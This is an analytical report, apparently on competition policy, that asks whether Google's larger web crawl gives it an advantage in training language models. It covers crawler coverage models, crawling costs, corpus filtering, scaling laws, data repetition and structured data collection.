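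Google's index covers hundreds of billions of pages, a figure the CMA's *Consultation* (2026) also uses. An index leaves out duplicates and junk, so 1.4 trillion fetched addresses cannot be ruled out. But CCBot may also fetch unusually few pages on Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare's review found that CCBot, GPTBot and ClaudeBot were the crawlers most often excluded completely by leading sites' robots.txt files, which Common Crawl obeys.

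Exclusion can't account for the whole gap, though. "Hundreds of billions" of pages means at least two hundred billion, which would be more than 90 times as many as in Common Crawl's August 2026 release. A reasonable guess is that Google reaches at least a hundred times as many pages as Common Crawl does in a month, but that the 714 figure isn't right for the web at large.

This comparison also somewhat understates Common Crawl's coverage, because a corpus builder can combine its monthly releases, including copies of pages that have since disappeared.

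The two measures agree more closely for Microsoft. The CMA estimated in 2020 that Google's index was about five times the size of Bing's, and Cloudflare's counts for Googlebot were 3.3 to 4.5 times those for Bingbot.

### How pages accumulate over many crawls

Developers can keep the pages from every crawl they run, so a company's lead in a single period may differ from its lead in total pages collected. Paris and colleagues study this accumulation with an urn model, similar to how ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many they catch again.

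The urn contains a ball for every page that the crawler could reach. In each round, the crawler draws a share *c* of the balls at random, records them and puts them back. A share α of the pages then survives to the next round, and new pages replace the rest one for one.

Nobody knows how many pages are in the urn, so a crawler's operator can't calculate *c* directly but can estimate it from the overlap between crawls. A page in one crawl appears again *n* rounds later only if it survives those rounds and the crawler draws it again, so the expected overlap is *c*αⁿ. The rate at which the overlap shrinks as the crawls get further apart gives α, and projecting the trend back to a gap of zero gives *c*.

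*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) estimated the coverage of 15 crawls of German university websites made between 2013 and 2021. Each crawl started from about 150 universities and stopped after roughly 100 million records. The paper estimated that 73% of pages survived a year, and that a crawl captured 46% of the pages it could have reached under its own rules, not 46% of everything the universities had online.

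Common Crawl required a more complex model. Paris and colleagues compared the overlaps between its crawls from 2020 to 2025 with a second measure, the number of different domains it had reached after several consecutive crawls. If every domain had the same chance of selection, both measures would have given the same values of *c* and α, but they didn't. The results fitted much better when the researchers divided the domains into a persistent core, about 40% of the total, that CCBot reaches every time and a shell that it reaches only sometimes. The two measures still disagreed somewhat, which suggests that some domains in the shell appear more regularly than others.

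In this finding, a domain counts as reached if CCBot fetches even one of its pages, so CCBot could visit a newspaper's site every month and still miss most of the articles. For the German crawls, where the researchers counted individual pages, the core was only about 0.06. A small crawler therefore probably reaches most of the prominent sites that Googlebot visits, and Google's lead is more likely to come from obscure sites and pages deep within large ones.

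### A worked example

The urn model also gives the share of live pages that a crawler has seen at least once. Call this share *S*. For a page to count towards *S*, it must have survived the latest round, and the crawler must either have drawn it in that round or have seen it before. Once *S* has stopped changing, this means that

*S* = α(*c* + (1 − *c*)*S*), which rearranges to *S* = α*c* / (1 − α(1 − *c*)).

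This illustration treats two months as one round and assumes that 97% of pages survive each round. Googlebot's coverage in the second count was 8%, so the formula gives a long-run coverage of 0.0776 / 0.1076, or about 72%. GPTBot's coverage was about 4.55%, which gives 0.0441 / 0.0741, or about 60%. Googlebot's 1.76-fold lead in each round shrinks to 1.2-fold in the long run because more of its visits are to pages it already has.

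Both crawlers take a fairly long time to reach their long-run shares, however. The next table tracks them starting with no pages crawled. The last column instead assumes that Googlebot has already reached its 72%, which is closer to the situation facing a company that enters the market now.

| Time crawling | Googlebot has seen | GPTBot has seen | Googlebot's lead if both start together | Googlebot's lead if it is already at 72% |
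|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 36% | 22% | 1.6 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 54% | 36% | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 5 years | 70% | 54% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| Long run | 72% | 60% | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |

A newcomer crawling at GPTBot's rate would therefore need about two years to see half as much of the web as Google, and a few more years to get most of the way to its own limit.

The choice of α has a moderate effect. The survival rate that Paris, Paris and Baumann found for German university pages is equivalent to about 95% every two months. With that value, Googlebot levels off at 60% and GPTBot at 46%, a 1.3-fold lead. With the original 97% and the autumn coverage figures, they level off at 79% and 54%, so a 3.2-fold lead would shrink to about 1.5-fold.

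A very slow crawler does not catch up, because pages disappear much faster than it finds them. In the example, 3% of pages vanish each round. GPTBot crawls more than that, so it can build up a large collection of live pages. CCBot crawls about 0.01%, on Cloudflare's figures, and would level off at about 0.4% of live pages. Googlebot's share would be 200 times as large.

The example's biggest weakness is its assumption that crawlers pick pages at random. In practice, they return repeatedly to the same popular pages, as the core in Common Crawl's data suggests. Suppose that 3% of all pages are permanent and that both crawlers fetch all of them in every round. Googlebot can then fetch only another 5% of pages per round, and GPTBot only another 1.55%. Applying the same formula to the rest of the web gives totals of about 64% and 36%. Google's lead is back to 1.8-fold, so the years of crawling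 have not reduced it. The 1.2-fold figure is therefore closer to a best case for Google's rivals than to a forecast.

### When a site refuses the crawler

The model also assumes that every page is open to both crawlers. If a site blocks GPTBot, *c* stays at zero for its pages however long OpenAI crawls.

Suppose a fifth of all pages are on sites that admit Googlebot but refuse GPTBot. This number is invented, and the real one depends on which sites do this. If GPTBot spends all its visits on the other four fifths, it will cover them a little faster than before and eventually see about 65% of them, or 52% of all pages. Googlebot would then eventually see 1.4 times as many pages as GPTBot, instead of 1.2 times as many. More servers would bring GPTBot closer to 80% of all pages, but couldn't take it past that.

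Cloudflare counts only successful requests, so its ratios don't distinguish between pages that OpenAI never tried to fetch and pages that sites blocked it from fetching.

### What a crawl costs

Common Crawl is a useful guide to the cost of crawling a few billion pages. The CMA worked out from Common Crawl's published emissions data that the crawler uses around 10,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, about as much as one American household. At 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, that would cost $1,500. Staff, storage and bandwidth cost much more, but Common Crawl, a small non-profit, can evidently afford them.

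The CMA collected evidence on the cost of crawling at Google's scale while deciding whether to make Google run a separate crawler for AI, a proposal it rejected. Google estimated that a second crawler would cost it more than £150 million a year, averaged over five years. This included building a second index, controlling which Google products could read it, and paying for the extra crawling, computing and storage. Google opposed the proposal, so it had a strong incentive to give a high estimate. It also told the CMA that such costs were very difficult to forecast and that its figures were only directional. Palmieri and Hufnagel, who wanted the CMA to adopt the proposal, point out that Google already runs nearly 20 other crawlers.

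The CMA estimated that running a separate AI crawler would cost Google an extra £30–45 million a year in electricity. It assumed that this crawler would add about 30% to Google's crawling, because OpenAI's crawlers were operating at around 30% of Googlebot's scale in July 2025. The estimate is therefore also a rough guide to what OpenAI might spend on electricity for crawling. It is very rough because the CMA started from Common Crawl's small electricity use, multiplied it by more than a thousand to allow for Google's greater number of requests, then scaled it up again to account for the images and scripts that Googlebot also downloads.

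Websites and their hosts would also pay, because they would have to send the same pages twice. The CMA put their data transfer costs at £25–50 million a year. The cost to each site would be small because the total would be spread over so many. For the lower figure, the CMA assumed that the second crawler would download the equivalent of 30% of Google's index each month, or 30 million gigabytes, at $0.12 a gigabyte. That comes to about $43 million for a full year, which the CMA converted to pounds, discounted and averaged over five years, the first of which had no running costs. The CMA treated the size of the index as the amount of data that Google downloads, although the two can differ a lot.

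As with licences, OpenAI could afford even Google's own figure of roughly $200 million a year, but a start-up or a university could not. A crawler built only for training might cost less, since it would not need a search index. But Google would be duplicating a crawl whose addresses it already knows, while a new company would have to find them.

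## How much additional pages improve a model

Having more pages than competitors helps only if the extra pages end up in a training corpus and teach the model something it would not have learned otherwise. Corpus builders discard most crawled pages, and small experiments suggest that choosing pages well matters more than fetching more of them. But developers now have so much computing power that good text is becoming scarce, which could make extra pages more valuable than before.

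### How much of a crawl survives filtering

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) reports how much each stage of filtering removed. Blocking adult and fraudulent sites, extracting text and keeping only English left 48% of Common Crawl's documents. Rules against spam and repetitive text cut this to 23%, and deduplication roughly halved it again. The remaining text still came to 5 trillion tokens.

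Later corpora started from more releases and varied widely in how strictly they filtered text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) had 36 trillion tokens left after basic filters, and deduplication and further filters cut this to 15 trillion. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) kept 3.8 trillion of 240 trillion tokens for its DCLM corpus. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), from the chip maker Nvidia, kept 4.4 trillion and added 1.9 trillion that a model had rewritten from crawled pages. FineWeb has since grown to more than 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026).

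| Corpus | Starting material | Text kept |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb (2023) | Common Crawl | 5 trillion tokens, from just over a tenth of documents |
| FineWeb (2024) | 96 Common Crawl releases | 15 trillion tokens |
| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | FineWeb | 1.3 trillion tokens of educational text |
| DCLM (2024) | All Common Crawl before 2023 | 3.8 trillion tokens, 1.6% of the total |
| Nemotron-CC (2024) | 99 Common Crawl releases | 4.4 trillion original tokens |
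| FineWeb (2026) | Common Crawl | More than 18.5 trillion tokens |

These rates understate the quality of web text, because much of what the builders removed was not in English. In *FLUX* (2026), which covers a sample of a 2025 release, the language check removed 81% of the tokens. The remaining filters kept just under half of the English text, before deduplication.

Duplicates are a bigger problem with measuring a crawl by its page count, because a crawler that fetches more pages will also fetch more copies. Su and colleagues note that about 80% of DCLM and FineWeb-Edu consists of near-duplicates, so DCLM has only about 1 trillion unique tokens.

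The pages that a larger crawl adds may also be worse than average. The FineWeb team tried deduplicating across all 96 releases, starting with the newest and working back. In one 2013 release, this removed all but a tenth of the text, because the rest recurred in later releases. A model trained on that tenth did worse than one trained on the removed text, and the team found that the tenth contained more adverts and lists of keywords. Text that persists on the web and gets copied seems to be better than text that a crawler finds only once. Google's lead probably lies largely in obscure pages, so those pages may be less useful than the ones everyone has.

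Better processing can also get more text out of pages a developer already has. The pipeline in *SWEb* (2024) extracted 60% more tokens than FineWeb's from the same Scandinavian pages. Su and colleagues got 29% more high-quality tokens by switching to a different text extractor, and found that standard rules deleted 18% of the high-quality text. Gains like these are not far short of Googlebot's lead over GPTBot in Cloudflare's second count, where Googlebot reached 76% more pages.

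Su and colleagues also came close to a direct test of whether extra text helps. They trained two models with 8 billion parameters, or weights, for 1 trillion tokens each, one using DCLM and the other using Nemotron-CC, which has about four times as much unique text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the DCLM model scored 53.4 and the Nemotron-CC model scored 53.0. But each model trained on only about 730 billion tokens of crawled text, less than the unique text in DCLM alone, so neither ran short of unique text. In a longer run of 15 trillion tokens, a model trained partly on Nemotron-CC scored 70.3, against 65.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which was also trained on 15 trillion tokens. This is weaker evidence that the extra text helped, because the two models' training differed in other ways.

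### Choosing pages by their training value

Common Crawl favours well-linked sites, but links are a poor guide to what a model can learn from a page. In *CRAW4LLM*, Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) tested an alternative on a research copy of 900 million English pages from a commercial search engine's index. They simulated a crawler that started from 10,000 random addresses, scored each new page it found with DCLM's quality filter, and followed the links on the 10,000 best. The crawler repeated this until it had 20 million pages.

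They compared it with a crawler that favoured pages with the most incoming links and one that chose pages at random. For each crawler, they trained a model with 411 million parameters on the crawled text and tested it on 23 tasks. As an upper bound, they trained a model on pages drawn from the best-scoring tenth of the whole collection. The table gives each result as a percentage of that model's score.

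| Order of crawling | Fetch 20 million pages and use them all | Fetch 40 million and use the best 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| By number of links | 69.5% | 83.3% |
| Random | 78.1% | 87.7% |
| By training value | 95.3% | |

Crawling by links did worse than crawling at random. Yu and colleagues estimated that the link-based crawler would need 96 million pages to match what the value-based crawler achieved with 20 million, or 21% as many. But the value-based crawler has to fetch a page before it can score it. Counting all the pages it fetched, it needed 48% as many as the link-based crawler.

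The upper-bound model is the most relevant to Google's position. Its training pages came from a pool 45 times as large as the set the value-based crawler kept, yet the model trained on the crawler's pages scored within 5% of it. A well-targeted crawl can apparently make a far larger one almost redundant. However, good pages were plentiful in this experiment. The best tenth of the collection came to 90 million pages, and each model needed only 20 million. Even a well-targeted smaller crawl is not enough for a developer that wants all the good text on the web.

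The models were also very small, and Yu and colleagues trained each one only once. The model trained on the value-based crawler's pages scored higher than the supposed upper bound in language understanding and world knowledge, so gaps of a few per cent may be noise. The large gap between value-based and link-based crawling is less likely to be noise.

### Sampling a site before crawling it deeply

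Scoring every page takes a lot of computing, so Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, looked at whole sites instead. Ostendorff, who works for Common Crawl, ran six quality filters and four subject filters on 3 million pages from about 530,000 sites. Depending on the filter, differences between sites accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in page scores, so a few pages are a fair guide to the rest of a site. The quality of three sampled pages had a correlation of 0.53 with the quality of the site's other pages, and sampling five pages raised this only to 0.57.

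One simple policy is to fetch three pages from every site, score them, then crawl the best sites fully. In simulations, this policy collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as crawling every site to the same depth. The advantage fell to 1.7 times as the crawler's budget grew, because a crawler that can fetch nearly everything gains little from being selective. Setting crawl depth by harmonic centrality, Common Crawl's own measure, barely helped.

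Ostendorff also estimated how many good pages Common Crawl had missed in its release for February and March 2024. For each site, he multiplied the number of addresses that CCBot had found but not fetched by the share of fetched pages that passed a strict quality filter. The total was 58 million. Half were on sites where CCBot had fetched less than a fifth of the addresses it had found, and news publishers and scholarly repositories accounted for a disproportionate share.

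At 1,000 tokens a page, those pages would contain about 58 billion tokens, or 0.4% of a 15-trillion-token corpus. Ostendorff notes that a similar shortfall in each of more than 100 releases would come to about 6 trillion tokens, a substantial addition. But that total counts a page once for every release that missed it, so the real figure could be far lower. The estimate also leaves out pages whose addresses CCBot never discovered and assumes unfetched pages are as good as fetched ones from the same site.

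Ostendorff showed how to collect more pages that score well on filters, but did not train any models and so did not measure how much those pages would improve one.

### What more text does to a model's loss

Developers often estimate the value of extra text with a scaling law, a formula that they fit to many small training runs and use to predict larger ones. It predicts the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. The lower the loss, the more probability the model gives to the tokens that actually come next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known version:

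*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*N* is the model's number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because language isn't perfectly predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text.

Hoffmann and colleagues found *B* = 410.7 and β = 0.28, which puts the third term at 0.084 for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. Googlebot led GPTBot by a factor of 3.2 in Cloudflare's first count and 1.76 in its second. Increasing the text by those factors would lower the loss by 0.023 and 0.012 respectively. A drop of 0.012 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.2% more probability, for example 50.6% instead of 50%.

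Later work suggests that even these small estimated gains are too high. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed much of the original data from a published chart and refitted the formula. It found that the original paper's fitting software had stopped too early, and that the paper had rounded β enough to distort its predictions. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) had separately fitted the formula to results for C4, Google's corpus from Common Crawl, and the two newer fits agree closely.

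| Fit | *B* | β | Drop in loss with 1.76 times the text | Drop in loss with 3.2 times the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 410.7 | 0.28 | 0.012 | 0.023 |
| The same, before rounding β | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2,085 | 0.3658 | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 1,488 | 0.3527 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) also checked whether errors in the model sizes used to fit the formula could have skewed it. They deliberately distorted the sizes and found no systematic change in *B* or β.

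Although the drop in loss is only 0.006, a competitor without the extra text would need a noticeably larger model to match it. Suppose Google trains a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3.1, on 26.4 trillion tokens, and a competitor has only 15 trillion. According to Besiroglu and colleagues' figures, the competitor could reach the same loss with about 1.5 times as many parameters.

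Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. The competitor's larger model would therefore take 1.5 times as much computation as a 405-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, while Google's would take 1.76 times as much because it is trained on more text. The competitor would spend less on training than Google, but its larger model would cost more to run for each user.

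The result is different for a bigger model. If Google's model had 2 trillion parameters, the competitor's would need 2.1 times as many to make up for the missing text, and training it would take about 1.2 times as much computing. If Google had 3.2 times as much text as the competitor, the competitor would need about 1.6 times as much computing.

For a given amount of computing, the best balance between model size and training data is about 20 tokens per parameter. A 405-billion-parameter model needs about 8 trillion tokens to reach that balance, so 15 trillion is plenty, but a 2-trillion-parameter model needs about 40 trillion. A larger corpus therefore reduces the computing needed for training only when the smaller one is too small for the model.

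These calculations are rough because they assume that the extra text is as good as the rest and contains no duplicates, which the FineWeb results give reason to doubt. They also apply the formula far beyond the training runs it was based on, which used no more than 500 billion tokens. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) tested the reliability of such predictions on four published sets of training runs. They extrapolated to 300 times the computing of the largest run, using versions of the formula that fitted the data at least as well as the standard one. The resulting estimates of the computing needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

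### Why good text is becoming scarce

A larger crawl is most useful to developers who have too little text for the size of their models, and many researchers think this shortage is now common. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) argues that data, rather than computing power, is now the bottleneck. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) makes a similar case and distinguishes between training limited by computing power, by data and by model size.

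Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cite an estimate that training a leading model takes about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the best use of that much computing would be a model with about 2 trillion parameters trained on 41 trillion tokens, more than twice the size of FineWeb. They also cite a forecast that training runs will reach 10²⁹ operations by 2030, which by the same rule would call for about 580 trillion tokens.

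The web may not have that much text. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated that 200 to 500 trillion tokens are available before strict filtering, a range that Mohri and colleagues cite. If developers kept only 1.6% of that text, as DCLM's builders did with their pool, they would have at most 8 trillion tokens.

A model that trains for many trillions of tokens on DCLM or FineWeb-Edu sees essentially the same text many times. Su and colleagues thought this could produce worse models, so they chose looser filters for Nemotron-CC.

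Google's crawl is more likely to matter if good text is scarce, because a developer that already has more than it can use gains little from extra pages. If developers are running out, even moderately useful pages could help Google, by an amount that depends on what other developers can use instead.

### Training on the same text again

The simplest substitute for new text is to train on the old text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the first few repeats are worth almost as much as new text, with diminishing returns after about four passes. In their formula, *U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and *R** is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. The repeated text is then worth as much as this many new tokens:

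*U* × (1 + *R** × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R**)))

If *R** is 15, four passes over a corpus are worth as much as a single pass over 3.7 times as much unique text, and forty passes are worth only as much as a single pass over about 15 times as much. By this formula, if Google had 1.76 times as much text as another developer, that developer could make up the difference by training on its own corpus twice. If Google had 3.2 times as much, four passes would be enough. But Google could repeat its text too, so a competitor would still be behind if both needed as much text as they could get.

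The formula also makes repetition look safer than it is, because it cannot represent a model getting worse. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of small models, with up to 16 passes over the same text, and found that each additional pass did more damage than the one before. This happens because of overfitting, in which a model learns the details of its training text at the expense of predicting new text. The simplest version of their scaling law counts repeated tokens as if they were new and then adds a penalty:

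*P* × *R* × *N*/*U*

*P* is a constant, and the penalty grows with the number of repeats and the size of the model relative to its unique text. A company with twice as much unique text can therefore train a model twice as large for the same penalty. This is a stronger argument for large crawls than the basic scaling law, because it suggests that unique text becomes more valuable as models grow.

Developers can reduce the penalty, however. Lovelace and colleagues cut it by about 70% with stronger weight decay, a training setting that pulls a model's weights towards zero. They also got better results by training larger models with fewer passes over the data. For 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computing, their formula gave three passes with 2.2 billion parameters, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' gave ten passes with 700 million. The larger model predicted text better and scored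 higher on other language tests.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, study what developers can do with a fixed corpus and unlimited computing. Besides repeating the text, they use stronger measures against overfitting, and they combine several models or train a model on the output of a similar one. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, accounts for the price of text. Under Bryant's formula, the best choice is a smaller corpus and more passes as text gets more expensive. A developer that must license pages Google can crawl for free faces roughly this choice, and repetition lets it spend money on computing instead of on more licenses.

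### Rewriting text with a model

Developers can also use a model to rewrite their text. Su and colleagues used Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, to turn 403 billion tokens of low-quality text into cleaner prose in the style of Wikipedia. They also had it rewrite 451 billion tokens of high-quality text as summaries, lists of facts, questions with answers, and other forms, which produced about 1.5 trillion new tokens. The high-quality text, a small part of the crawl, yielded more than three times as much new text, a bigger increase than Googlebot's lead over GPTBot in either of Cloudflare's counts.

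The results were good, at least for small models. Su and colleagues made a high-quality version of their corpus from the best original pages and the question-and-answer rewrites. A model trained on it scored 59.0 on MMLU, compared with 53.4 for a model trained on DCLM. Better selection of the original pages may explain some of this gain.

Su and colleagues used the model only to rephrase facts already in the text. If the only guide to repairing an old gear hub is on a page that the crawler never fetched, this kind of rewriting cannot add it to the corpus. Rewritten text is therefore a better substitute for more examples of good writing than for obscure knowledge. Developers can also have models write material from scratch, but those models can use only what they have already learned.

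### Whether the worst pages are worth keeping

Few crawled pages survive filtering, but Mohri and colleagues question the assumption that the rest are useless. They took a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, the strictest keeping 2.1% of the text. They trained models of various sizes on each version and on the unfiltered sample.

The unfiltered text was the worst choice for small models and short training runs. But models with at least 330 million parameters did better on it than on any of the five filtered versions, given enough passes over the data. Large models could even learn from pages whose words the researchers had shuffled, probably because related words still appeared together. Most junk doesn't seem to stop such models from learning what is useful.

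If this holds at full scale, raw crawl size will eventually matter much more than it does now, and Google would benefit even if most of its extra pages are poor. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of DCLM's pool would beat using RefinedWeb's filtering at about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ they cite as an estimate for a leading model. They still expect filtering to help models trained with far fewer than 10³⁰ operations. They extrapolated from samples of no more than 10 billion tokens, so Mlodozeniec and Frei's warning applies strongly to their estimate.

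### Small languages and specialist subjects

Extra pages are likely to matter most where text is scarcest. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a Portuguese corpus of 320 billion tokens from Common Crawl and other open sources. That is less than a fiftieth of the text in FineWeb, although Portuguese is one of the world's most widely spoken languages. For the German corpus used in *From Data to Device* (2026), only 1.9 million of 2.3 billion documents from one Common Crawl release were usable, or 0.08%.

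Scaling laws suggest that enlarging a small corpus improves a model far more than enlarging a large one by the same proportion. Using Besiroglu and colleagues' figures, multiplying the size of a 41-billion-token corpus by 1.76 lowers the loss by 0.051, compared with 0.006 for a 15-trillion-token corpus. The actual difference is probably smaller, because a model can apply some of what it learns from English to Portuguese. But it can't learn the names of Portuguese villages or the details of Portuguese law this way if no English page mentions them.

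*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) is a 41-billion-token corpus of European Portuguese. Its builders used Arquivo.pt, Portugal's web archive, so they did not need a search company's crawl. Most of the text comes from news media and blogs. For some languages, a national archive may be able to supply much of what Common Crawl lacks, but only if it is willing and legally able to share its collection.

Google may have less of an advantage in small languages, where extra text would be most useful. Many of these languages are spoken in Asia and Africa, where Googlebot's lead over GPTBot in requests was relatively small. But the regional figures don't separate languages within a region, so the size of Google's advantage in small languages is unclear.

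Specialist subjects have a similar shortage. Lovelace and colleagues note that developers often have the computing power to use far more mathematics and code than existing collections contain. A larger general crawl will find some more of this material, but a crawler aimed at it could find more with the same number of fetches. Yu and colleagues found that pages with high training value tend to link to others like them, so a developer can start from good sources it already knows and follow their links. Some of the missing text is inside files that a crawler has already found. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (2026) reports that the PDFs Common Crawl had cut short held 63% of the text in a large PDF collection, so fetching those files in full would have added more text than the complete ones contained.

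## How structured data collection differs from web indexing

Structured data collection means gathering chosen records or document types, with known fields, from chosen sources. A developer who needs more mathematics, code or Portuguese law can collect it this way or look for it in a larger general crawl. A search company's crawler can help find sources, but developers get much of this material by bulk download, under licence or by paying people to write it. Search companies also hold data about their own users, which is separate from their crawl data.

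### One catalogue, two jobs

| | Indexing crawler | Purpose-built collector |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find any page that might answer a search | Fill known fields, such as name, price and stock |
| Choice of addresses | Follows links across the whole web, favouring important pages | Starts from chosen sources and takes only pages of the right type |
| Depth within a site | As far as the site's fetch budget allows | Every matching page |
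| Extraction | Records the page's words and ranking signals | Copies particular values into columns |
| Updates | Returns more often to pages that change or that searchers want | Returns when a field is likely to have changed |
| Test of success | Searchers find what they need | The records are complete and correct |

Suppose an online shop sells 8,000 bicycle parts. A search engine's crawler follows a link to the site, fetches the homepage and main category pages, and then fetches deeper pages until it reaches its crawl limit for the site. If it stops after 1,000 pages, the search engine may lose very little, because other shops sell the same parts and it can show their pages for the same searches.

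A price-comparison service needs records for all 8,000 parts that a shop sells, so a collector that returns only 1,000 has failed. The programmer gets the product addresses from the shop's sitemap or category pages, then writes rules that specify where each field appears on the page. At one request every three seconds, the collector finishes in under seven hours. It can fetch the prices again every night and ignore the shop's blog.

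*Making Failure Safe* (2026) describes an AI agent framework that splits web data collection into narrow tasks. A list collector only gathers links from category pages, and a detail collector only extracts the fields from a single page. Other types search by keyword, operate interactive pages, download files, or call an API, an interface through which a site supplies records directly to software. The bicycle shop needs a list collector and a detail collector, while a government site that publishes its notices as PDFs also needs a file collector.

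Extraction rules written for one shop rarely work on another, and they can break when a shop redesigns its pages. A broad crawler can run the same code on millions of sites, so it is much better for gathering general text in bulk, even though it does a poor job on any one catalogue.

### Product pages missing from Common Crawl

In March 2012, Hepp (2012), a computer scientist who studies online shopping data, questioned early statistics drawn from Common Crawl, which listed 25,000 product offers in a crawl of 1.7 billion pages. He knew of more than 25 million from his own unsystematic list of sites. A few weeks later, he suggested that the gap arose because the crawler prioritized well-linked pages. He thought this approach might be fine for training machine-learning systems but "a dead end" for extracting structured data, which tends to be deep inside sites.

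Stolz and Hepp (2015) measured the gap in *Towards Crawling the Web for Structured Data*, using the labels that many shops add to their pages from schema.org, a shared vocabulary that lets software identify details such as a product's name and price. They drew 100 sites at random from the 109,651 with labelled offers in Common Crawl's December 2014 release. Sixty-eight had a sitemap. For the 61 whose sitemaps listed no more than 10,000 addresses, they fetched the listed pages and counted those with product offers.

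The table gives the average number of product pages per site. A level 0 page has no folders in its address after the site's name, a level 1 page has one, and so on.

| Level in the address | In Common Crawl | Through the sitemap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 292 | 67 |
| 1 | 5.8 | 159 | 28 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 189 | 53 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 72 | 28 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 23 | 7 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 2 |
| All levels | 21 | 739 | 34 |

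Common Crawl had about 3% as many product pages as could be reached through the sites' sitemaps. It had one product page for a florist whose sitemap led to 409.

Stolz and Hepp found 87% of the product pages in the top three levels, although they had expected most offers to be deep in the sites. A page's address does not reliably show its depth, because a shop can give thousands of products an address directly under its homepage and still make visitors click through many lists to reach them. Common Crawl had pages from every level down to the sixth. Stolz and Hepp concluded that its crawler could reach deep pages but left most sites early, probably because of how it set priorities.

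A broad crawler can also waste fetches. Common Crawl had 9,996 pages from one hotel's site, nearly all of them from an events calendar, although the site's sitemap listed only 63 pages.

The study was small, and its averages depend heavily on a few large shops. The sitemap crawl came six months after Common Crawl's release, so some of the missing pages may not have existed when Common Crawl visited. Sitemaps aren't always reliable either, and Common Crawl says only that some are accurate. But these problems are unlikely to explain a 34-fold gap.

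The results don't show that Google misses the same pages as Common Crawl. Google probably has many more product pages, because shop owners often send their web addresses directly to the main search engines, as Stolz and Hepp note, and Google has far more capacity. A competitor could get these pages too, since sitemaps are public and a crawler fetching one page every three seconds could fetch 739 pages in about 37 minutes.

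### Using a free crawl to find sources

A competitor would also need to know which sites to visit, and Common Crawl is quite good for finding them. The Web Data Commons project extracts and publishes schema.org labels and similar markup from Common Crawl. Brinkmann (2025) reports that 51% of the 2.4 billion pages in the October 2024 crawl contained such markup, up from 5.7% of the pages examined for the project's first release in 2010. The number of sites labelling products rose from 581,000 in 2017 to 3.3 million, and the number labelling local businesses rose from 231,000 to 1.5 million over the same period.

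A developer could use the list of 3.3 million shops to crawl each one through its sitemap, much as Stolz and Hepp recommend. At an average of 739 product pages per shop, the total would be about 2.4 billion pages, roughly the size of one monthly Common Crawl release. The real total could be much higher, because that average comes from a small sample that left out the largest sitemaps. Even so, a well-funded developer could collect the world's product pages without a search engine.

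Developers of language models may have little reason to collect every product page, because thousands of nearly identical descriptions add little to a general corpus and deduplication would remove many of them. These pages are more useful for training models to do specific tasks. *The WDC Schema.org Data Set Series* (Brinkmann et al., 2023) mentions recognising when two shops sell the same product, sorting job adverts into categories and answering questions. A shop's labels supply the correct answers for such training by marking which text on the page is the product's name and which number is its price. Missing product pages are a serious problem for price comparison, as Hepp suspected in 2012, but probably a minor one for a general chatbot.

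### Focused crawlers and language models

A focused crawler is a compromise between the two methods. It follows links across many sites, as an indexing crawler does, but is designed to fetch only pages on a chosen topic. *Learning Representations and Agents for Information Retrieval* (2019) notes that this is more efficient because the crawler visits fewer pages. It describes a program trained to choose which links to follow through a large network of pages, with questions from the quiz show Jeopardy! as its goals.

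A focused crawler that only follows links like those that worked before will keep finding the same kind of source, so it also needs to try unfamiliar sites. Stolz and Hepp describe a crawler by Meusel, Mika and Blanco that balances the two, using what it has already found to predict which addresses are likely to contain structured data.

Language models can now do some of the work that used to require separate rules for each site. *Web Page Classification using LLMs for Crawling Support* (2025) uses them to recognise homepages and feed pages, which tend to link to new material. A crawler can then check those pages for new articles without revisiting old ones. Simple rules often fail to identify such pages because layouts vary so much.

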